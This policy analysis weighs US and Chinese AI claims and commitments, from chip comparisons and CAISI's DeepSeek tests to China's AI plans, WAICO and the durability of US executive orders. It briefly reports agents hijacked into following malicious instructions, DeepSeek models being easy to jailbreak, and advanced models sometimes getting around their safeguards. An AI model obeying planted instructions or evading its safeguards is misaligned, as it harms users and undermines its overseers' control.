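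Engineers have also taken apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that some of its wiring is more tightly spaced than in Intel's 18A process, but that its transistor density is 38 percent lower. An official in Beijing could truthfully cite the wiring, while an official in Washington could truthfully cite the transistor density. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, adds that the chip is much less energy-efficient than its international competitors. A phone chip is only indirect evidence about AI chips, but it shows what SMIC can manufacture.

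Sales are harder to interpret. Nvidia once had about 95 percent of the Chinese market, according to Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, but Huawei has since overtaken it. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) explains that American export controls first held up sales of the H200, and that by the time President Trump allowed them, Beijing was encouraging companies to use Chinese chips. Either policy could have led Chinese companies to buy from Huawei, even if its chips were worse.

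How developers use the chips is more informative. Shen (2026) reports in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that more Chinese laboratories are trying domestic chips for the earlier stages of training. A laboratory that trains an important model on poor chips risks wasting months of work, though some may take that risk under political pressure.

### American officials on the American lead

On November 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and that he thought they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips four days earlier, and Bessent said in the same interview that the right restrictions would be in place. A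 large American lead would suggest that such controls were working.

His estimate is hard to test because he did not name a measure. "Many years" may be right for energy efficiency or the number of top-quality chips produced. Iluvatar's results suggest a smaller gap in the speed of a single chip, if they are accurate. The shortage of orders doesn't show how large the gap is, since Beijing was discouraging purchases of Nvidia chips anyway.

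Bessent had sounded much more worried earlier in the year. In June he said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, as Seth (2026) reported in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September, at an event hosted by the conservative news site Breitbart, he said that if China were to "pull away from us on AI, then nothing else would matter." *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) notes that Trump had given similar warnings, largely aimed at people who wanted to slow AI development or limit data center construction. State lawmakers were introducing such limits at a record pace.

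These statements are compatible, since a country can be years ahead in chips and still fear losing its overall lead. But Bessent's emphasis changed with his argument. He could use a rival's progress as a reason to build data centers and its lag as evidence that export controls work. Analysts should give little weight to either statement when estimating how far ahead the United States is.

A claimed lead can also be a reason to avoid commitments. When Trump and Xi agreed in September on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

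### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government testing body, has produced more precise evidence. The administration's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models and publish the results. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some public and others built privately with universities and other federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) gives the main results.

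| What CAISI measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Performance | The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Hijacking of AI agents | In simulations, agents using R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions |
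| Jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards) | R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek by saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." His department oversees CAISI, whose tasks include advancing American leadership in AI. The release was therefore also a message to companies choosing between American and Chinese models.

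Lutnick claims more than the results support. Solving over 20 percent more tasks is a clear lead, but the other figures mostly don't measure how advanced the models are. The jailbreaking result shows how easily someone can bypass a model's safeguards, which matters to a company that wants to use the model but not to a comparison of national research. The cost result shows that one American model was cheaper, which doesn't mean American models generally were. The narrative test looked only for Chinese government narratives, so it can't show whether American models repeat American ones.

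Outsiders also cannot rerun the private benchmarks, and CAISI chose which models to compare. But private questions make it harder for a developer to train on the answers, which was one of the problems with K2 Think. Anyone who doubts the public part of the comparison can download DeepSeek's models and repeat it. CAISI also published a finding unwelcome to Lutnick, that downloads of DeepSeek models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025. The numbers are therefore considerably more trustworthy than the quotation above them.

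The 2025 results are also a poor guide to the gap a year later, because DeepSeek had moved on to V4.1-Flash by October 2026.

### Military AI

None of these methods works well for weapons. A foreign laboratory cannot download a targeting system, and a rival that captured one might learn little about how it performs in battle. The strategist Edward Luttwak said that advanced military systems are "black boxes" in peacetime. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) recounts Luttwak's comparison of Cold War navies. Soviet designers crowded their warships' decks with missiles and antennas, while the Americans put missiles in silos inside the hull. The American technology was far superior, but the Soviet ships looked more formidable. A parade of drones is similarly limited as evidence, because spectators see the aircraft but not the software.

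Governments can also use partial disclosure to mislead. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how they worked. Holmes thinks governments can often get the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by revealing what a weapon can do and withholding the technical details. A rival then has to decide whether to believe the claim without the details needed to check it.

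Secrecy can also limit what a government knows about its own forces. Green and Long describe classified American war games in which many participants could not learn how secret systems worked and had to trust that they would perform. One participant called the systems "magic pixie dust." An official who has only been told that a military AI system works may therefore overstate its abilities in good faith.

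Even without secrecy, a promise about how a military uses AI would be hard to verify. Bessent reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in major military decisions. An inspector might find a human operator at every console and still not be able to tell whether that person makes the decisions or merely approves whatever the system recommends.

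## China: plans addressed to officials and companies

DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* explains that China's State Council sets a general direction in a national AI plan, and ministries and local governments then work out the concrete measures. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which unveiled Wu Dao 2.0, is part of one such local effort, the city of Beijing's Zhiyuan Plan.

The central government needs this cooperation because local governments spend much of the money. Their share of China's public spending on science and technology rose from 48 percent in 2007–2011 to 59 percent in 2015–2016, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Local officials are also responsible for economic growth in their areas, so they compete for AI companies, investors and engineers. MacroPolo (2018) reported that one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into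 a venture capital fund for AI and offered 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved there.

This system also rewards officials for appearing active. Ding's essay on local AI policy quotes an analysis of Made in China 2025, an earlier industrial program. The analysis found that local authorities overstated the funds they had collected "in order to signal compliance with central government policies." A province's AI announcement can therefore also be domestic signaling, aimed at the national leadership.

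### The New Generation AI Development Plan

The State Council published this plan on July 20, 2017. Most of the text, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), is research topics and tasks for Chinese institutions. The council put a group of senior officials in charge, set up an office in the science ministry to carry out the plan, and asked for annual assessments. Under the heading "public opinion guidance," it also called for publicity about new achievements to build support for AI across society.

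The plan has targets for three dates.

| Year | Technology | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some areas | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall, with China as the main center of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

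The plan lists China's weaknesses, including a lack of major original results in areas such as algorithms and high-end chips, and far too few top researchers. Such a list could help persuade ministries and provinces to spend money, but a government trying to impress its rivals would have little reason to publish it.

The plan mostly describes foreign countries as competitors or as sources of technology and customers. It also promises that China will take part in the global governance of AI and promote "the establishment of international AI organizations," but it names no partner, sum or deadline.

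On paper, China has met its industrial targets early. Its core AI industry was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This is three times the target for that year and more than the target for 2030.

Estimates of the industry's size depend heavily on what counts as AI. *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (Zeng, 2020) cites an estimate of 57 billion yuan for 2019 and notes that most forecasts for 2020 were far below the official target of 150 billion. To get from 57 billion to 1.2 trillion in six years, the industry would have had to grow by about 66 percent a year. The spread of chatbots and data centers might explain growth that fast, but counting more companies as part of the core industry would also produce a much higher figure.

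### Competition among provinces and ministries

Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, argued that the 2017 plan formalized work that local governments and companies had already begun. The city of Tianjin, for example, had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan. Many foreign analysts, by contrast, took the plan as proof of a single strategy directed from the top.

Ding also found signs of infighting among ministries. A 2016 plan had given four central agencies, including the science and industry ministries, a mandate to advance AI. The 2017 plan put the new office inside the science ministry and left out the other three. In December 2017 the industry ministry issued its own three-year plan, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) describes as one of several that filled in the State Council's general goals. The ministry asked 30 leading companies to help develop its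 indicators, so some of the companies it wanted to mobilize helped decide how it would measure success.

Zeng's evidence comes mainly from the provinces. By the end of 2016, 14 provinces had already announced a total of 20 AI plans. All 14 issued more after the State Council's announcement, and many of the later plans continued or modified the earlier ones. Zeng calls this "old wine in a new bottle", because officials could get central support for projects they were running anyway.

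Local governments' targets did not form a national strategy either. Eleven provinces and cities set 2020 targets for the size of their core AI industry that totaled 344 billion yuan, more than double the national target of 150 billion. Shanghai's target (100 billion) and Sichuan's (50 billion) together equaled the national one. Companies exaggerated as well. Zeng cites a Deloitte report estimating that at least 90 percent of China's supposed AI companies were not really AI companies, and that such companies used the label to obtain state subsidies.

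The sum of the targets shows that nobody in Beijing had divided the work among the provinces. It is weaker evidence that the plan failed or that the leadership did not care about the result, because targets of 344 billion would have been about right if the central government expected provinces to deliver only half of what they promised.

In a later article, *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) argues that the central government presents AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Securitization means describing an issue as a threat to security, which makes unusual spending or controls easier to justify. The government can draw on old anxieties about technological backwardness and on the Party's concern for its own survival. Zeng thinks this language works at home but could push the industry toward an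 inward-looking nationalism that harms China's chances of leading in AI.

### Evidence that the aims are real

Other analysts take the strategic goals at face value. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), in a history of Chinese AI policy, writes that the leadership believed state-directed development of AI could help close the technological gap with the United States. Zeng quotes Xi Jinping similarly calling AI "an important strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition and insisting that China must control the core technologies itself. Zeng accepts that the remark reflects great-power thinking, but regards economic growth as the main goal and geopolitical influence as an addition to it.

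Ding's report contains further evidence for the strategic view. Two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called the 2016 victory of Google DeepMind's AlphaGo over a champion Go player a "Sputnik moment." The plan's similarities to the Obama administration's AI reports suggest that its drafters had studied those reports closely. In October 2017 the science ministry announced an AI chip project meant to beat the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40 by a factor of 20, a more specific target than a slogan would have needed.

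The two views concern different questions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Ding and Zeng show that the plan was written for people in China and that those people used it for their own ends. The strategic view concerns whether the leadership meant what it wrote. Leaders can be sincere when they address their own officials, and may have more reason to be, since officials who misunderstand the goal will spend money on the wrong things. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, take a middle position, arguing that central and local governments both instruct companies and collaborate with them to pursue their aims.

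The 2017 plan gives foreign governments fairly good evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted to build, but it contains almost nothing about what they would refrain from building. Washington's reaction, covered in a later section, depended on the evidence of what they wanted to build.

### "AI Plus" and its adoption targets

By 2024 China's problem had shifted to adoption. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding (2024) argued that the country was worse at spreading AI through its economy than debates about its innovations suggested, citing, among other evidence, its limited adoption of earlier information technologies. In August 2025 the State Council issued opinions on an "AI Plus" initiative that addresses this weakness directly.

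The State Council addresses the opinions to "the people's governments of all provinces" and the ministries (CSET translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, 2025). It sets tasks in six areas, from science and industry to public administration and global cooperation. It puts the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, in charge of coordination and tells regions to adapt the policy to local conditions. Its target for the use of new smart devices and AI agents is more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but the text doesn't specify whether these are percentages of people, companies or tasks.

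Ministries and provinces responded much as they had after 2017. The manufacturing plan calls for 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, and other plans cover energy and education. In October 2026 the industry ministry added a plan for software. Its targets for 2028 are 100 flagship AI agent applications and more than 20,000 large software companies with AI development platforms, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

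Chongqing has its own AI plan for 2026 to 2030, and China has more than 30 national pilot bases where companies can try out applications, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). A subsidiary of Inspur, which developed the Yuan 1.0 model, is building one of these bases in Jinan and has promised 20 demonstration projects. The bases are better evidence of implementation than a new plan, because somebody had to pay for them and outsiders can visit.

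Adoption is harder to judge because Chinese readers could find two very different official figures within three days at the start of December 2026. The NDRC put the "penetration rate" of AI in key industries above 80 percent. An industry ministry official said that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to Global Times' *China's core AI industry exceeds 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

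Both figures can be true if one counts companies and the other counts industries. Suppose a country has ten key industries with 100 companies each, and 30 companies in each industry use AI. Only 30 percent of companies have adopted it, but an official could report a penetration rate of 100 percent because every industry has some AI in it. The NDRC coordinates the initiative, so it has a reason to prefer the more flattering measure. Neither figure shows whether China will meet the 2027 target, which concerns devices and agents.

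### Texts written for foreign readers

The state broadcaster's English-language summary of "AI Plus" differs in emphasis from the Chinese document, which describes AI as an "international public good" in the last of its six areas. CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) applies the phrase to the whole roadmap, before giving the adoption targets. It also reports the targets for smart devices but omits AI agents. Nothing in it is false, but it would give a foreign reader the impression of a more outward-looking policy than the one the provinces received.

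China also writes texts for other governments. Xi presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. It urges states to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI, opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development, and supports discussion at the United Nations of a new international institution. Premier Li Qiang followed it in July 2025 with the Global AI Governance Action Plan, announced at a conference in Shanghai three days after the White House published America's AI Action Plan. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

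The two documents are calls for joint action, and neither is a signed agreement between China and another state. They still have a clear foreign audience. Developing countries that want cheap models and help with infrastructure have reason to like them, and the passage on exclusive groups is easy to read as criticism of American export controls.

On July 16, 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in Shanghai. The signatories included Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Stan (2026) calls the agreement a treaty in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing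 and described the organization as a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

WAICO is the closest of these proposals to an international commitment. China's foreign minister and 28 other governments signed a text, and those governments would notice if China lost interest. WAICO also gives some support to the view that the 2017 plan stated real aims, since the plan's drafters wanted new international AI organizations nine years earlier.

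WAICO may commit China to supporting an organization, but its published aims contain no specific promise of restraint. Xinhua reported that signing made the 29 countries founding members, but it mentioned no ratifications and gave no date for the agreement to take effect. It listed the aims as promoting cooperation and ensuring that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair." A government could meet these aims by hosting conferences and training foreign engineers, without holding back any model.

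Coverage of the launch also told domestic readers about China's standing in AI. Xinhua's report described China as "a global leader in AI development" and then gave the size of its AI industry.

### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety, meaning protection from accidents, and security, meaning protection from deliberate harm, so translators have to choose between them each time. CSET's translation of the "AI Plus" opinions notes that it uses "safety," "security" or both at the translator's discretion, and the wording varies considerably within the document.

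| Part of the "AI Plus" opinions | English wording | What the passage concerns |
|---|---|---|
| General requirements | "security and controllability" | A principle for the whole initiative |
| Public administration | "safety and security" | Workplace accidents, disasters, policing, national security |
| Global cooperation | "safe, reliable, and controllable" | The development of AI in general |
| Supporting measures | "security capability" | Opaque models, hallucinations, biased algorithms |

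A reader who searched the English translation for "safety" would miss the passage on hallucinations and bias, which many American researchers would call safety problems. They might also think the promise of "safe" AI in the passage on global cooperation refers to accidents and loss of control. The passage on public administration uses *anquan* for a system that includes policing and national security, then immediately calls for AI that identifies and responds to risky information online.

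Former officials and experts agreed in a 2025 consensus text from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the Chinese word *anquan* does not correspond exactly to "AI security" as Americans use it. In the United States, that term mostly refers to weapons of mass destruction, cyber operations and loss of control. A Chinese official could therefore promise to improve AI *anquan*, keep the promise by tightening controls on what chatbots may say about politics, and see no contradiction. American officials who had expected tests for biological weapons risks would feel cheated.

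Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned in May 2026 that "AI security" could become a general excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggested the two governments discuss terminology and risk frameworks. Until they do, an analyst should check whether a joint text that uses the word *anquan* also lists specific harms and tests, because without them each government can define the promise for itself.

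### Which safety promises bind anyone

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, signed a set of AI safety commitments organized by an industry alliance with close ties to the industry ministry. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behavior and protect their data and infrastructure. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that ignored them would not break any law or violate an obligation to a foreign government, but it might annoy the ministry, which can have serious consequences in China.

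The China AI Safety and Development Association dates from February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It brings together existing universities and research institutes and gives foreign AI safety institutes a Chinese counterpart. It is not a regulator and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its existence is useful for diplomacy, but other governments can learn little from it about what Chinese developers will do.

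China sets binding rules for AI through regulations separate from its plans. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow regulations on content, training data and user protection. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, explains these measures as an effort to preserve domestic stability after ChatGPT made Chinese leaders worry about losing the technological competition and about threats to their ideology and the regime.

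Some evidence suggests that the regulator applies these rules. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024. It also said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first part of a 2025 campaign against misuse. These are the regulator's own figures, and they measure its activity better than they measure compliance. A registered service may break the rules later, and a large number of penalties could mean either strict enforcement or widespread violations.

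| Text | Whom it binds | Who could penalize a breach | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan and "AI Plus" | Ministries and local governments | The central leadership | Official industry and adoption figures |
| Company commitments of December 2024 | The signatories, without legal force | Nobody formally; officials could apply pressure | Mainly what companies choose to publish |
| Generative AI rules of 2023 | Companies serving the Chinese public | The internet regulator | Registrations and penalties |
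| WAICO agreement | Member states, once it is in force | Other members | 29 signatures |

The strictest rules in the table are also the least useful to foreigners. They apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a laboratory could develop a dangerous model for internal use, or offer a service only to users abroad, without violating them.

DeepSeek's case shows how little the voluntary commitments guarantee. Nine months after DeepSeek signed them, CAISI found that its R1-0528 model was easy to jailbreak. This does not prove that DeepSeek broke the commitments, because it had promised to test its models but had not promised any particular result. A foreign government that wanted protection from such a model would need a commitment that set a threshold for test results, and a Chinese agency able to enforce it.

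## United States: strategies and orders that a later president can revoke

China's 2017 plan has targets for 2030, and the party that set them will very probably still be in power then. An American president leaves office after four or eight years, and most federal AI policy consists of documents that a president can issue or revoke without Congress. A foreign government therefore needs to know whether the document it is reading is one that the next president could revoke this way.

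| Instrument | Whom it binds | How a later government can undo it | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Nobody directly; agencies use it as guidance | Ignore it or publish another | America's AI Action Plan (2025) |
| Executive order | Federal agencies, and companies where Congress has given the president power over them | Sign a new order | Biden's AI order (2023) |
| Final agency rule | The companies or people it covers | Make a new rule, or pass a law against the old one | Controls on chip exports |
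| Statute | Everyone it covers, including the president | Pass another statute | National AI Initiative Act (2020) |

*Executive Orders*, a guide written for Congress (Richards, 2021), explains that an order stays in force after the president who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or somebody revokes it. A new president may revoke it quickly. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post notices telling employees that they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's decision in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush's in 2009, each within about a month of taking office.

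Agency rules are harder to reverse. To repeal a final rule, officials must generally publish a proposal, consider public comments and then issue a new rule (Carey 2016, *Can a New Administration Undo a Previous Administration's Regulations?*). A rule still unfinished on inauguration day lacks this protection. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report to it every quarter. It had not finished the rule when Biden left office, so the next administration could stop it by not finishing it.

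Statutes last longest because a president cannot revoke them by signing a new order. Congress can write an order's terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, but it has not done this for AI safety. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, lists five federal laws that give agencies AI-related duties. None of the five sets safety rules for the companies that develop AI models.

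### What survived of Biden's 2023 order

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023, two days before Britain opened the first international AI safety summit. The order gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks, by the Government Accountability Office's count. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, describes the order mainly as a way to protect Americans and promote American innovation, but the timing suggests that Biden also had foreign governments in mind.

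Owen Daniels of CSET discussed the order in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 2023. According to the summary in CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023), he argued that clear signals of intent can help governments avoid dangerous miscalculations about AI.

The order was a reasonable guide to Biden's intentions, because he had publicly given agencies instructions with deadlines and would have faced criticism for dropping them. But an audience cost falls on the leader who made the promise, and Biden never broke this one. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order, so Donald Trump would have disappointed his own supporters by keeping it. In the condition A + P ≥ G, A was therefore negative for Trump, the only person who could revoke the order after January 2025. Even if Daniels is right about Biden's intentions, a foreign government would have been wrong to expect the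 policy to last.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). Three days later he signed a new order that required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance (Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

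| Part of Biden's AI policy | What happened to it | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports from developers of the most powerful models | Ended | Depended on the order |
| AI Safety Institute | Continued; renamed CAISI in June 2025 | Commerce had created it under its own powers |
| AI officers and risk rules in federal agencies | Mostly continued under new guidance | The new administration also wanted agencies to use AI |
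| Computing resources for researchers | Continued | Agencies and companies were already contributing |
| January 2025 order on AI data centers | Revoked in July 2025 | Trump issued his own |

According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, the institute survived because Commerce set it up under powers the department already had, even though it announced the institute the day after Biden signed the order. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* adds that agencies had already finished much of the work Biden had assigned. Revoking an order does not withdraw completed reports or dismiss staff hired to carry it out.

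The rules for the government's own use of AI changed little when the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) replaced two Biden-era memos with two new ones in April 2025. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) finds that agencies still had to appoint chief AI officers and list their uses of AI. For "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about access to services, they still had to test systems before using them and let people intervene. OMB shortened the list of such uses, dropping election infrastructure, for example, and gave agencies until April 2026 to comply.

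Foreign governments probably cared most about the reporting requirements, because these gave the US government information about models that could cause harm abroad. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The AI Race Isn't Real* describes these requirements as basic, and even they did not outlast Biden's term. The surviving parts of the order mostly helped agencies do things that Trump also wanted, so they are weak evidence that the order constrained anyone.

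An institution can also survive with a different purpose. After the AI Safety Institute became CAISI, foreign partners still had contacts in Washington, but those contacts now also had to promote American leadership in AI.

### The 2025 Action Plan, audience by audience

Trump's January order gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. The White House released America's AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, and Trump promoted it at an event hosted by a technology investors' podcast and a forum for technology executives and politicians. The choice of hosts suggests that the main audience that day was domestic.

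The plan mostly assigns work to federal agencies. Many of its recommendations begin with "Led by" and the name of a department, and AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which reproduces the text, classifies it as applying mainly to the government. The plan also contains messages for other audiences. The last column of the table below draws on an audit in Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

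| Audience | What the administration offered or threatened | What it had done by August 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Fewer rules and faster permits for data centers | Asked companies which rules hinder AI; moved two projects into a faster permitting process |
| Workers | Retraining, apprenticeships and research on job losses | Opened an apprenticeship website; announced about $50 million in retraining grants |
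| States | Less AI funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules | Set up a task force to challenge state laws in court |
| Congress | Very little | Asked in March 2026 for a national AI standard |
| Allies | American AI exports, but tariffs if they undercut American export controls | Received 78 applications for export packages; named no winners |
| China | Tests of Chinese models and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | Published several tests; made no major changes to Biden's chip controls |

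The administration tells workers it has a "worker-first AI agenda." The Treasury was to clarify when employers could pay for AI training tax-free, and other agencies were to train electricians and other workers needed to build data centers. These promises address worries about lost jobs, and people outside the United States have little reason to care whether Washington keeps them.

Like China's 2017 plan, America's AI Action Plan admits weaknesses where they support its case for action. It says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and it calls the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems "poorly understood."

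The administration wanted to export American AI to every country willing to join its "AI alliance," but it also wanted allies to copy American export controls. It recommended secondary tariffs and rules extending American controls to foreign-made products for use against allies that sold China goods American companies could not. An ally could reasonably conclude that joining the alliance required adopting the controls.

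The plan made no offer to China. In a consensus text for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, American and Chinese experts who met in Beijing in October 2025 summarized the plan as a call for American dominance in AI. They also noted that a tough stance can be a way to gain leverage in negotiations. The passages on China may therefore have had a foreign purpose as well as a domestic one, but they contain no promise that China could hold the United States to.

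### The Genesis Mission and the order against state laws

In November 2025 Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy program to speed up scientific research with AI by combining federal datasets with the national laboratories' supercomputers. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That comparison might alarm a rival, but the order's instructions are for the energy department. The department had 270 days to show that the system could work on at least one scientific problem, and it could spend only what Congress made available. The order does not commit the United States to anything toward other countries, though the mission could still change the balance of scientific power.

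The December 2025 order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) addressed a domestic conflict between the federal government and the states over AI laws. In the Action Plan, the administration had warned states against burdensome AI laws but promised not to interfere with "prudent" ones. In the order, Trump said he had revoked "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry." The order set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge and linked that process to decisions about federal grants. The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force the next month.

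Trump could not cancel state laws by signing an order, because that takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. The order therefore announced a policy that Trump had failed to get through Congress, which shows how small his win-set was on this subject.

The dispute matters abroad because states have made some of the few binding safety rules for American AI developers. In September 2025, for example, California adopted a law on the most advanced models. A foreign government may take some comfort from that law but has no agreement with California to enforce, and federal lawyers may try to overturn it.

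### How much agencies carried out

Agencies may not carry out an order even if nobody revokes it. In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Lawrence, Cui and Ho of Stanford University looked for public evidence that agencies had carried out two executive orders from Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They could verify the implementation of fewer than 40 percent of the requirements. They also found that 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not published required plans identifying their powers to regulate AI.

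Some agencies may have done the work without publishing it. Still, all three texts had the force of law and one was a statute, so greater legal weight did not guarantee that agencies would carry out the requirements. Putting a policy in a statute makes it harder for the next president to revoke, but does less to ensure that agencies have enough staff to implement it.

GAO found similar delays. In December 2023 it made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies for meeting their AI requirements. GAO reports that by July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations.

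For the 2025 Action Plan, the Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations and checked their status on August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 | 7% |
| Partly carried out | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The administration had carried out 7 percent of the plan, or 59 percent if partial work counts. "Completed" means only that an agency had produced what the audit calls a public administrative output, such as guidance. The audit found much less evidence of trained workers, new power supplies or finished data centers. These figures are not comparable with the Stanford ones, because the Action Plan contains recommendations rather than legal requirements and was only a year old.

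Agencies did best on tasks they could finish by issuing a document, and worse on those that needed money from Congress or agreement from companies and other countries. This is the most telling pattern for foreign governments, because an international commitment usually needs at least one of these: money or agreement.

### A more cautious policy in 2026

The administration had presented the Action Plan as a way to win a race by removing rules. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the administration's later change of course partly to evidence that advanced models sometimes got around their safeguards. Another reason was Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model very good at finding flaws in computer code that attackers could exploit. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted on military uses of its models.

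In May 2026 Trump withdrew a draft order on AI security without signing it. The Hoover Institution quotes him as saying it "could've been a blocker" to American AI development. On June 2 he signed a weaker order, the voluntary scheme for government testing of models before release. It authorizes the National Security Agency to decide which models are advanced enough to qualify. But according to *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), the order includes a clause saying it cannot be read as permitting "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting."

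That clause is a promise to industry, and the order makes no comparable promise to allies. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* points out that the order does not mention allies or any coordination with other countries. The testing could still protect people abroad if it led a company to fix a dangerous model, but no other government could require it.

### Exporting American AI, and cutting off foreign users

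The export program came closest to a promise to other countries. Under an order Trump signed on the day he released the Action Plan, groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and software, the Commerce Department selects some, and federal lenders help finance the sales.

In its last days, the Biden administration proposed worldwide rules on access to advanced chips, which provoked a backlash from allies and partners, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. Allies therefore had reason to welcome the Commerce Department's announcement in May 2025 that it would rescind the rules. The department also told its officials not to enforce them in the meantime. That instruction bypassed the protection that final rules normally have, since a rule that nobody enforces has little effect even if it remains formally in force.

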